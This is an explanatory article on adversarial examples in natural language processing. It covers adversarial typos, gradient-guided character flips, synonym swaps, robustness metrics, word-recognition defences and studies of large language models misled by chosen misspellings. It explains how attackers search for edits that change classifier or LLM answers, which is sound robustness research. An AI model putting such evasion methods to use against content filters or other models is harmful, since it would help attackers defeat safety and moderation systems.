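# Adversarial Typos, Human-Readable Attacks and Gradient-Based Adversarial Examples in Natural Language Processing

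## What counts as an adversarial example in text

An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately made or altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The idea took its present form in image recognition. In natural language processing (NLP), the input is text, such as a spam email with a misspelled drug name, a film review with one word replaced by a synonym, or a news item with a single wrong letter.

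People write some of these alterations by hand. Programs find others, sometimes by using gradients, which are derivatives taken from inside the model. One altered word can be a typo, a human-readable attack and a gradient-based example at once, though discussions of the subject often treat these as separate categories. "Typo" describes the edit, "gradient-based" describes how it was found, and "human-readable" describes whether people can still read the result.

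### Classifiers, losses and gradients

Most of the definitions come from work on text classifiers. A text classifier takes a text and calculates a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as positive and negative for a film review. It then picks the label with the highest probability. Training on examples with known labels sets the parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in this calculation.

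Training a classifier requires a measure of its error, called the loss. A common one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. This loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a news classifier with a report on the hundredth birthday of Soweto, the South African township. The classifier initially gave the correct label, "World", a probability of 57%, so the loss was −ln 0.57, or about 0.56. When they changed the word "mood" to "mooP", the classifier switched to "Sci/Tech" with a probability of 95%. That left at most 5% for "World", which raised the loss to at least 3.0.

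A gradient is a list of derivatives, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one number in the calculation changes. During training, a program takes the derivatives with respect to the parameters and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed, take the derivatives with respect to the input, and use them to look for a change to the input that increases the loss. An adversarial example found this way is gradient-based.

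Computing a gradient requires access to the model's parameters. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has that access and black-box if the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Both terms are still standard, and slides by Vassilev for the US standards institute NIST list them alongside a grey-box category. Access is one part of a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Black-box attackers can still use gradients indirectly. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) describes training a substitute model on the target model's outputs and computing gradients on the substitute.

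### How a misspelled word reaches the model

A model calculates with numbers, so software first converts the text into numbers. The classifier that misread "mooP" took its input one character at a time, but most current language models use subword tokenisation, in which a tokeniser splits the text into strings, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an ID number, which the model uses to look up a vector (a list of numbers). Strings enter the vocabulary mostly because they are frequent in a large body of text, so common words tend to have their own token and rare strings tend to be split into pieces.

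Most misspelled words are rare strings. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares how different tokenisers handle "doctor" and the typo "doctro". The GPT-4o tokeniser keeps "doctor" whole but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while the Llama 3.2 tokeniser splits "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro". A person sees two letters out of order, but the model receives vectors for different strings. Some of these pieces have unrelated meanings of their own. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025), "young" is one token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg".

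Models often recover the intended word despite a typo, and in Tsuji and colleagues' tests the larger models did so more reliably than the smaller ones. With a tokeniser that works byte by byte, "doctro" differs from "doctor" only in the order of two symbols, so the typo does not split the word into different tokens.

### Why "too small to see" does not carry over

For images, the usual definition rests on size. An image is a grid of pixel values, and the attacker may move each value by at most some small amount ε. One well-known method, which Zhang and colleagues set out, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

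η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, J the loss and η the noise to add. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page from the documentation of the open-source attack library TextAttack, shows a picture of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after a small change of this sort. The two pictures look the same to a person, so we know without a separate check that the correct label hasn't changed.

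Text can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. A model that works on characters typically represents "d" as a vector with a 1 in the place for d and a 0 everywhere else, and adding 0.01 to each entry gives a vector that doesn't represent any letter. The attacker therefore has to replace whole characters or words, and can use the gradient only to estimate which replacement would raise the loss most. Readers can see the replacement. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, conclude that indistinguishable changes have no clear analogue in text.

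Some text attacks are invisible because they change the encoding but not how the letters look. A Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а" look identical on screen but have different code numbers, and some characters have no width. Altıntaş and colleagues include both in their tests. Misspellings and synonyms are visible, so they need a different definition.

Small edits can also change what a text means. Deleting "not" from a film review may flip its correct label, and a classifier that then changes its answer is right. A definition for text therefore needs a separate requirement, known as validity, that people would still give the altered text its original label. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) treats a mistake as a departure from the answer of an ideal judge, or "oracle", and points out that the oracle's answer is unknown for many altered sentences. If a review is borderline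 between two sentiments, a small edit may change which one is correct. In practice, human readers usually stand in for the oracle. Whether human perception belongs in the definition at all is disputed, and Henderson and colleagues relay the objection that including it would make people immune to adversarial examples by definition.

Morris and colleagues propose counting an attack as successful if it fools the model and meets stated constraints, which may cover meaning, grammar, the amount of change and whether a reader would suspect tampering. The last of these concerns naturalness. A text is natural if readers believe a person wrote it and no machine altered it. A sentence full of odd synonyms can be valid, because its label still applies, and still seem unnatural.

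### Standard, attack and robust accuracy

The perturbation set is the set of all altered versions of an input that an attacker is allowed to use. Once somebody has fixed it, accuracy splits into three quantities, which Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, define in a form equivalent to this:

```
standard accuracy = average over (x, y) of  1[ f(x) = y ]
attack accuracy   = average over (x, y) of  1[ f(a(x)) = y ]
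robust accuracy   = average over (x, y) of  min over x' in B(x) of  1[ f(x') = y ]
```

f(x) is the label the classifier assigns to the text x, y is the correct label, B(x) is the perturbation set (which normally includes x itself), and a(x) is the version of x that one attack produces. 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum in the last line, a single wrong label anywhere in B(x) counts as a failure on x.

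This example uses an invented classifier and three very short reviews. The rules allow one edit per review, either swapping two neighbouring letters inside a word or dropping one letter from inside it, but the attack tries only swaps.

| Review | Correct label | Answer to the original | Answer after the attack | Worst answer to any allowed edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a tedious film" | negative | negative | negative | negative |
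| "a beautiful film" | positive | positive | negative ("beuatiful") | negative |
| "a charming film" | positive | positive | positive | negative ("chrming") |
| **Accuracy** | | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Someone who ran only this attack would miss "chrming" and report an accuracy of 67%. A more thorough attack would lower the same model's accuracy to 33%. Attack accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it depends on the quality of the attack as well as the model.

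Real perturbation sets are usually too large to check in full. If each word may contain one typo that leaves its first and last letters unchanged, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions, by Jones and colleagues' count. They could compute robust accuracy exactly only because their defence maps many spellings onto one encoding, which leaves few distinct inputs to test. Averaged over six tasks, their best system had a standard accuracy of 76.1%, an attack accuracy of 73.4% and a robust accuracy of 71.3%. Ordinary BERT, a language model then commonly used for classification, scored 86.2% on unaltered text and 6.6% under attack. Its robust accuracy is unknown but can't be higher than 6.6%.

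Many papers instead report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a working alteration. In an example from TextAttack, a model classified 157 of 200 film reviews correctly, a standard accuracy of 78.5%. The attack skipped the 43 reviews the model had already misclassified and succeeded on 128 of the 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The model still classified the remaining 29 correctly, so its attack accuracy was 14.5% (29 of 200). When an attack skips misclassified inputs, attack accuracy equals standard accuracy times one minus the success rate (0.785 × 0.185 ≈ 0.145). Figures from different papers may need this conversion before they can be compared.

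### Three questions that separate attacks

TextAttack divides an attack into a goal, a transformation, constraints and a search method. When the goal is always a wrong label, attacks differ mainly in which edits they allow, how they find a harmful one, and how a human reader must interpret the edited text.

Looser constraints can make an attack's search method look better than it is. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, and reported a higher success rate than an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues compared the two search methods under the same constraints, the genetic algorithm did better. TextFooler's published success rate was higher because its constraints were looser.

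The table below compares TextFooler with three attacks that change characters. One changes "mood" to "mooP". Another comes from spammers. Lee and Ng's *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* lists spellings from real spam, such as "v1@gra" and "mort gage", that people could read but most text-based filters of the time could not recognise. In the third, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) tried every allowed one-character edit until the classifier's answer changed, as described in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*.

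| Attack | Edits allowed | How the attacker finds one | What a reader must make of it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer's misspelling (Lee and Ng) | Extra, missing or replaced characters and spaces | By hand, presumably with some trial and error | Recognise the word | "viagra" → "v1@gra" |
| Exhaustively searched typo (Pruthi and colleagues) | A swap, drop, insertion or neighbouring-key slip inside a longer word | A program tries every option on the classifier | Understand the sentence as before | "beautiful" → "beuatiful" |
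| Gradient-chosen flip (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | One character for another, if the result is not a known word | A program ranks the flips by the gradient | Understand the sentence as before | "mood" → "mooP" |
| Synonym swap (Jin and colleagues) | A word for a near-synonym of the same part of speech | A program queries the classifier for its scores | Find the same meaning in a fluent sentence | "great" → "gargantuan" |

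The reader column gives the attacker's aim, which an attack may not achieve. TextFooler replaced "Great" with "Gargantuan" in "Great character interaction", a result that Morris and colleagues list among those that would make a reader suspicious.

Programs carry out three of these four attacks, and only one of the three computes a gradient. The exhaustive search for a single typo uses only the classifier's answers. TextFooler uses the scores. It deletes each word in turn, records how far the score for the correct label falls, and replaces the most important words first. Against BERT on short film reviews, this took 166 queries on average. Jin and colleagues note that gradients would make the choice of words trivial, but they assume a black-box attacker without access to them. An automatic attack therefore need not be gradient-based, and an attack can also use gradients for only some of its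 steps. Tsuji and colleagues, for example, used gradients to pick the words that most influenced a model's answer and then inserted a random letter or digit into each.

Readers also can't tell from the finished text how someone found it. A black-box program that tried every upper- and lower-case letter in every position of the 98-character Soweto sentence would need about 5,000 queries, and "mooP" would be among its results. The gradient method estimates the effect of every possible flip from one forward and one backward pass through the model. This takes much less computation, but both methods produce the same typo, and most people will still read it as "mood".

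## Adversarial typos: misspellings chosen to change a model's answer

An adversarial typo is a misspelling that an attacker chooses because it changes a model's answer but leaves the word readable to people. Pruthi and colleagues took the rules for their edits from research on how people read. Their program tries every edit the rules allow and needs no gradients.

### An exhaustive search for one harmful edit

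The rules allow four kinds of edit, all of them inside a word:

- Swap two neighbouring letters ("beautiful" → "beuatiful").
- Drop a letter ("downbeat" → "dwnbeat").
- Add a letter ("downbeat" → "dowqnbeat").
- Replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard ("downbeat" → "downbwat").

The first and last letters stay the same. The program also skips stopwords, which are very common words such as "with" and "from", and words of fewer than four letters.

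If no single edit changes the classifier's answer and the attacker may make a second one, the program keeps the edit that left the classifier least confident and then tries every allowed edit on the remaining words. A sentence with 1,000 possible edits has about half a million pairs, but this greedy search needs only about 2,000 queries. It can miss two edits that do harm only in combination, so the worst-case accuracy under two edits may be lower than the measured figure.

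The rule about first and last letters comes from Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis on letter position and a 2003 web page by Matt Davis on scrambled words. Both describe people understanding text whose inner letters are out of order, as long as the outer letters stay in place. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, survey later work and report that people read long sentences of such words with little loss. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, scrambled one sentence with the outer letters fixed and again with every letter free to move. "Adversarial attacks" became "Aadrreavsil aacttks" in the first version and "idaAasvrler tstkaac" in the second.

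This research concerns the order of letters, so it supports the swap rule better than the other three. Dropping or replacing a letter removes information that a scrambled word still contains, so Pruthi and colleagues also needed to test readers directly. They used 50 reviews that the classifier had misclassified after the attack altered them, and 50 unaltered ones. The sentiment was clear to readers in 48 of the altered reviews and 49 of the unaltered ones. This is good evidence of validity for one or two edits in a film review, though the test didn't cover naturalness.

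### Why subword and character models did worse

The classifiers labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Three of them used a BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a sentence in both directions, and took their input as words, characters or both. The fourth was BERT, which uses subword tokenisation. The last column below gives the attack success rate for one edit, calculated from the other figures.

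| Input to the model | Unaltered text | One edit | Two edits | Success rate, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% | 26% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% | 30% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% | 54% |
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 49% |

These results are from 2019, and BERT is a small model by current standards. Its accuracy with two edits is far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. This is possible because the program tests edits on the classifier before choosing one, so it can search every sentence for an edit that causes a wrong answer.

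Character and subword models cope worse than word-level models, even though most of a misspelled word is still there for them to use. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of different inputs an attacker can create. A word-level model replaces any word that isn't on its fixed list with a single "unknown" symbol, so "beuatiful" and "beautful" produce the same input, and the attacker can do little more than delete the word. In a character or subword model, nearly every misspelling produces a different input, and the attacker needs only one of them to change the model's answer.

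By the same reasoning, edit types with more variants should do more damage, and they did. With one edit, BERT's accuracy was 64.1% for swaps, 59.2% for drops, 54.3% for keyboard slips and 46.2% for additions. For example, "beautiful" has seven inner letters, which allow six swaps and seven drops. It also has eight gaps between its letters, and any of 26 letters can go in each, which allows 208 additions.

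### Sensitivity: counting the attacker's options

Pruthi and colleagues turned this idea into a measure, which they call sensitivity. They defined it for a word recogniser, a program that sits in front of the classifier and tries to restore the intended words. In a form equivalent to theirs:

```
sensitivity = average over s of  #distinct{ V(W(s')) : s' in A(s) } / n
```

Here s is a sentence, A(s) is the list of its n altered versions under one type of edit, W is the recogniser, and V converts the recogniser's output into the classifier's input. To estimate the average, they picked one word at random in each sentence and altered it in every way the edit type allowed.

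"Beautiful" makes the formula concrete. Its six swaps are "baeutiful", "beuatiful", "beatuiful", "beauitful", "beautfiul" and "beautiufl". Suppose first that there is no recogniser, so W leaves the text alone:

- A word-level classifier receives "unknown" all six times. That is one distinct input out of six, a sensitivity of about 0.17.
- A character-level classifier receives six distinct inputs out of six, a sensitivity of 1.

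The gap is wider for additions. The 208 additions produce 201 different strings, because doubling an inner letter gives the same result whether the new letter goes before or after the old one. The sensitivity is 201/208 (about 0.97) for the character-level classifier and 1/208 (about 0.005) for the word-level classifier, assuming none of the strings is on the word-level classifier's list.

Now suppose a recogniser restores four of the six swaps to "beautiful" and fails on the other two. If it passes those two on unchanged, a character-level classifier receives three distinct inputs, and the sensitivity is 3/6. If it replaces both with the same neutral word, the classifier receives only two, and the sensitivity falls to 2/6. The recogniser makes two mistakes either way, but the neutral word leaves the attacker with one wrong input to use instead of two.

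Low sensitivity isn't enough by itself. A recogniser that turned every word into "a" would have the lowest possible sensitivity, but it would remove the information the classifier needs.

### The word-recognition defence

The recogniser that Pruthi and colleagues built extends an earlier design by Sakaguchi and colleagues, which draws on the same reading research as the attack. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between, ignoring their order. "Beuatiful" and "beautiful" therefore have the same representation, and swapping inner letters has no effect. A small neural network then uses the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word. The researchers trained the network to restore words in film reviews that they had misspelled at random.

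The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so it needs a fallback for words outside it. Pruthi and colleagues compared three: leaving the word as typed, passing it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, and replacing it with "a", which is about as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

| Fallback for unfamiliar words | Words restored wrongly | Sensitivity | BERT, unaltered text | BERT, one edit | BERT, two edits |
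|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recogniser | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Leave as typed | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Replacing unfamiliar words with "a" protected BERT best, even though it restored the fewest words correctly. The second recogniser restores more words correctly, but it can turn different misspellings of one word into different wrong words, and an attacker can search these for one that changes the label. Using "a" as the fallback leaves the attacker only one wrong result to try.

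But the advantage is small and depends on the task. Pruthi and colleagues also attacked BERT on 200 pairs of sentences, where it had to decide whether both sentences meant the same thing. The "a" fallback lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0% because it overwrote correctly spelled names. After one edit, accuracy was 84.5% when unfamiliar words were left as typed and 82.5% with the "a" fallback. A missing name usually matters little when classifying a film review, but it may matter when comparing two sentences.

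Training BERT on misspelled reviews helped much less than using the recogniser did. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under a one-edit attack only from 45.8% to 47.0%, and adding randomly misspelled reviews to the training data lowered it to 41.0%. Pruthi and colleagues observed that these models learned their training examples well but failed on typos in words that weren't in those examples.

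The defence also assumes that the attacker follows the reading rules. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption with an attack called Charmer, which can insert, delete or replace characters anywhere, including spaces and first letters. Charmer puts a test character in each position and measures how much the loss rises. It then tries every available character in the 20 positions where the loss rose most, and keeps the edit that gives the highest loss. It repeats this until the answer changes or it reaches its edit limit, which was ten for film reviews.

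Against BERT with the recogniser in front, Charmer succeeded on 70.34% of reviews when it obeyed all the reading rules. This is consistent with the 75.0% accuracy in the table because Charmer could make many more edits. With every other rule in place, allowing it to change first letters raised the success rate to 98.58%, and allowing it to change last letters instead raised it to 93.91%. The recogniser takes the first and last letters as separate parts of its input, so a wrong first letter badly disrupts its output.

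Some of these edits may go beyond what the reading research supports. Abad Rocamora and colleagues accept that an edit may make a single word unreadable if the sentence keeps its overall meaning, and they measured similarity with a sentence-encoding model, which is weaker evidence of validity than a test with human readers. Their result still shows that the protection was narrow, because a spammer has no reason to leave first letters unchanged.

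Hardening also helped them much more than it had helped Pruthi and colleagues. Training BERT on one-edit Charmer examples cut the attack's one-edit success rate from 64.02% to 20.34%, but lowered standard accuracy by about five points.

### A gradient for the word, a keyboard for the typo

An attacker with access to the model doesn't need to try every word. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, used the gradient to decide which word to misspell and the keyboard to limit how. Their program works in four steps:

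1. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's vector and measures the length of each gradient. A long gradient means that a small change to that vector would change the loss a lot.
2. It finds the word containing the token with the longest gradient.
3. It makes a list of plausible typos for that word: slips to nearby keys, extra or missing letters, swaps, sound-alike spellings and common misspellings from a list on Wikipedia.
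4. It tries these typos on the model. If one changes the answer, the program stops. Otherwise it keeps the highest-scoring typo and returns to step 1, until it has used up its allowance.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues also put typos into the words with the smallest gradients and into random words. They again tested BERT on the same kind of film reviews.

| Typos allowed | High-gradient words | Random words | Low-gradient words |
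|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

A single typo lowered the score by 23.9 points in a high-gradient word and by 1.2 points in a low-gradient one, although a typist could have made either. In one sentence, the program changed "inspire" to "inspird", which BERT's tokeniser splits into "ins", "pi" and "rd". These typos are gradient-based adversarial examples that people can still read.

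The gradient is most useful for the first few typos. After that, it kept pointing to words that already contained a typo, and accuracy leveled off at 53%. From seven typos on, choosing words at random lowered accuracy more. Sun and colleagues suggest that a determined attacker should combine the two methods.

Much of the damage was specific to BERT. Sun and colleagues also tested the typos chosen against BERT on an older classifier built on whole-word vectors. A single typo lowered the older classifier's accuracy from 85.4% to 79.0%, and BERT's from 92.9% to 70.3%. This fits the finding that word-level models lose less accuracy, but the comparison favors the older classifier because the typos were selected to hurt BERT.

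Typos hurt question answering more than sentiment analysis. On SQuAD, where the model must find the answer to a question in a passage, one typo in a high-gradient word of the question lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 80.4% to 23.6%. Even a typo in a low-gradient word lowered it to 41.8%.

### Harmful typos are not the conspicuous ones

Sun and colleagues also asked ten people to look for typos in 100 of the sentences, giving them three seconds per sentence. The table shows the average number of sentences in which people noticed a typo.

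| Typos allowed | High-gradient words | Random words | Low-gradient words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| 3 | 25.1 | 39.9 | 33.4 |
| 5 | 18.8 | 45.6 | 41.3 |

People were least likely to notice typos in high-gradient words. Sun and colleagues think this is because low-gradient words are often very common ones, such as "the" and "it", which look odd when misspelled. Their example is a review that begins "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", where the typo is easy to notice but doesn't change the model's answer.

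The difference is probably smaller than the bottom row suggests. The program stops as soon as the answer changes, and a typo in a high-gradient word often changes it at once. Many sentences in the high-gradient column therefore contained fewer than five typos, while most in the low-gradient column would have needed all five. The top row is a fairer comparison because each sentence has one typo, and the gap there is about four sentences in 100. The test does show that people overlook most single typos when they read quickly, and that a typo can do a lot of damage without being easier to spot.

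Sun and colleagues found insertions the least harmful kind of edit, while Pruthi and colleagues found them the most harmful, probably because Pruthi and colleagues allowed a larger set of possible insertions. Their program could add any letter anywhere inside a word. Sun and colleagues used only insertions that a hurried typist might make, such as "applee" for "apple", which often leave most of the tokens unchanged.

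Eger and Benz tried a much wider range of misspellings on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Their benchmark, Zéroe, includes scrambled letters, missing vowels, words run together, phonetic spellings, stray punctuation inside words, and letters replaced by lookalikes. It selects words and letters at random, without using the model, so the results measure average damage and are weak evidence about the worst case. Phonetic spellings lowered RoBERTa's score by at most 10 points, even with 80% of the words attacked. Stranger edits did severe damage even without a search for the most harmful ones. Stray punctuation at the same level lowered the score by more than 80 points when the task was to label each word's part of speech. Lookalike letters lowered it by more than 40 points with only 20% of the words attacked, when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

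### Adversarial typos in reasoning problems

Large language models write out an answer instead of choosing from a short list of labels, so an attacker needs a different loss. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, chose a fixed sentence as the target, "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question", and looked for typos that made the model more likely to produce it:

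L(Q′) = −log p(T | Q′)

Here T is the target sentence and Q′ is the misspelled question. The attacker tries to lower this loss, rather than raise the loss on the correct label as in attacks on classifiers. The idea is that a question that pushes a model towards giving up should also make it reason less well, even if it never gives up.

The search resembles that of Sun and colleagues. The program ranks the words by gradient, draws from the top-ranked words, and makes a batch of candidates by substituting a nearby key, doubling a letter, dropping a letter or adding a space. It computes the loss for each candidate, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats the process once for each allowed edit.

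On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, chosen typos lowered the accuracy of the open model Mistral-7B from 43.7% to 38.6% with one edit, 27.1% with four and 19.2% with eight. Four random typos lowered it only to 39.2%. For Gemma-7B, another open model, four chosen typos lowered accuracy from 39.9% to 29.8%, while four random ones left it almost unchanged at 40.3%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the choice of typos.

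The most common edit was an extra space, which is hardly a misspelling. Gan and colleagues suspect that extra spaces are rare in training data. A reader can easily miss a double space, so these edits are probably valid in most cases. But in one multiple-choice question about what an objective should not be, the attack changed the option "Time-bound" to "Tie-bound", which is a different word. Gan and colleagues infer from the large overlap between the original and edited questions that people would not notice the edits, but asking readers would be a stronger test.

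Gan and colleagues then tested the typos they had found with Mistral-7B on other models. With eight edits, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 68.5% to 53.4% for Mixtral, a larger open model. In a sample of 100 problems, it fell from 72% to 58% for the version of ChatGPT available then and from 88% to 81% for GPT-4. The search never ran against GPT-4, and typos chosen against it could lower its accuracy further, so Gan and colleagues go too far when they read its small loss as a sign of human-like comprehension.

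An attack can be much more successful when its search runs on the target model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran a faster version of Charmer directly against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which they used to classify film reviews. The attack succeeded on 95.47% of the reviews with an average of 2.55 character edits. TextFooler, the synonym attack, succeeded on 85.79% and changed about 21 characters per review.

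### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, attacked three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 285 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Typos from DeepWordBug generally lowered accuracy less than word replacements did, and Dubrovsky and colleagues concluded that modern models are considerably more resilient to typos. But DeepWordBug, which works out which words matter most to the model and then puts random typos in them, is a fairly weak attack. In the tests on Llama 2, it succeeded on 50.82% of film reviews, little more than half of Charmer's rate. The MMLU results therefore don't show how much accuracy would fall under an attack that searched for typos more effectively.

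In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether typos harm models by breaking words into unfamiliar tokens. They fed models correctly spelled mathematics problems one character at a time, so that no word kept its usual tokens. Qwen3-32B's score fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82.8% to 69.6%, and the smallest Qwen3 model from 58.9% to 24.0%. Large models can evidently read words in unfamiliar pieces, so broken tokens don't fully explain why typos harm them.

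Actual misspellings still cause substantial losses. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misspelled 10% of the words in four reasoning benchmarks, with one random typo per word. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Model | Unaltered text | Keyboard slips | Letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
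| GPT-5.4, reasoning on high | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering made the losses larger. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) also used random typos and found that misspelling 5% of the words lowered GPT-4o mini's score on a broad knowledge test from 82.10% to 74.85%.

Nobody chose these typos to fool a model. If they are valid, GPT-5.4's accuracy under them is still an upper bound on its robust accuracy against an attacker who may misspell 10% of the words. Searching for typos that change the model's answer would probably lower its accuracy further.

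As with BERT, the damage depends on which word is misspelled. Zhu and colleagues took mathematics problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and put swaps either in that sentence or in the part needed for the solution. Averaged over four open models, accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the swaps were in the needed part and by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant sentence, a drop that could be due to chance.

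Zhu and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs some tokens more heavily than others. The tokens of misspelled words drew a disproportionate share of it. Gan and colleagues had seen something similar when changing "much" to "muxh" moved Mistral's attention to an irrelevant phrase. When Zhu and colleagues gave the models the attention pattern from the correctly spelled problem but left the misspelled tokens in place, three of the four models did worse. Restoring both the attention pattern and the original tokens recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the four.

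The more the typos broke up a problem's tokens, the more likely a model was to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. No other single measure that Zhu and colleagues tested predicted these switches better. But errors that imitate text-scanning software split more words than letter swaps did, and they lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's scores less on the mathematics problems. The model scored 95% on unaltered text, 91% with scanning errors and 79% with swaps. Zhu and colleagues think this is because scanning errors leave pieces the model has often seen before. Each score comes from only 100 problems, but together with the results of Zhuo and colleagues, the scores suggest that a typo's effect depends on which pieces a word breaks into, as well as how many.

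Correcting the text first, as Pruthi and colleagues did, did not consistently help. For Llama 3.1 8B, a spelling checker recovered 30% of the loss from keyboard slips on questions about a passage, but it made the loss from letter swaps slightly worse. Asking the model to correct the text itself reduced accuracy on the same questions from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage that it needed for the answer. Pruthi and colleagues had seen a milder form of this problem when their recogniser overwrote names.

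Some of the loss on mathematics problems may not count as an adversarial effect, because Zhu and colleagues' program can change digits as well as letters. Among problems that a model had solved before the edits, it then failed 77% of those in which a swap hit a number and 33% of the others. If "12" becomes "21", the correct answer changes, and a model that solves the new problem is still marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues note that no spelling checker can recover the original number, since the new one is just as well formed. A human reader usually couldn't either, so these edits fail the test of validity. This can't explain all of the damage, because accuracy also fell on the three benchmarks that don't involve arithmetic. On one of them, a test of everyday physical reasoning, keyboard slips lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 89.2% to 72.5%.

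## Misspellings that people write themselves

People misspell words by accident, because a finger slips or they don't know the spelling, and on purpose, for example writing "v1@gra" to get a banned word past a filter. Neither takes any computation, and people who misspell on purpose usually have to guess which spellings will work. In the attacks of Pruthi and colleagues and of Gan and colleagues, a program instead tests many typos on a model and keeps the most harmful.

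### Accidental errors in machine translation

Real misspellings made older translation systems perform much worse. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, collected French errors from Wikipedia's edit history, German ones from Wikipedia and from texts by language learners, and Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. They then took transcripts of TED talks and substituted a misspelling for every word they had one for, which changed 40% to 51% of the words in the test sets.

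They scored the translations into English with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores of a system they trained themselves, which builds its representation of each word from the word's characters.

| Translated from | Unaltered text | Real misspellings | Letter swaps | Keyboard slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 42.5 | 17.4 | 10.5 | 8.3 |
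| German | 34.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 6.4 |
| Czech | 26.0 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 7.1 |

The real misspellings look milder than the artificial ones, but they affected far fewer words. The artificial keyboard slips changed a letter in every word, and the swaps changed every word of four or more letters.

Real misspellings lowered Google Translate's score on French from 43.3 to 16.7, and correcting the text first with Google's spelling checker raised it only to 21.4. In Czech, the spelling checker lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2. The checker often offered a long list of possible word forms, and Belinkov and Bisk always accepted the first suggestion.

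Training on artificial errors barely helped with real misspellings. A French system scored 17.4 on them without such training and 18.7 after training on scrambled words and keyboard slips. Training on real misspellings raised the score to 36.0, though some of them also appeared in the test texts. Of about 40 real German misspellings that Belinkov and Bisk examined, 34% followed the sound of the word and 32% left out a letter, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren", but the artificial errors included neither kind.

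*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reached the opposite conclusion on the same collection of talks. Training on artificial errors made a newer type of system much more robust to texts with many real misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk's negative result may therefore have depended on which artificial errors or systems they used.

### Typing errors in twelve languages

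Collections of real errors are small, so Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that imitates a typist. The program, MulTypo, picks longer words more often, in proportion to the square root of their length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word. It favors letters towards the end of the word. It then makes one of four errors, using the keyboard layout of the language:

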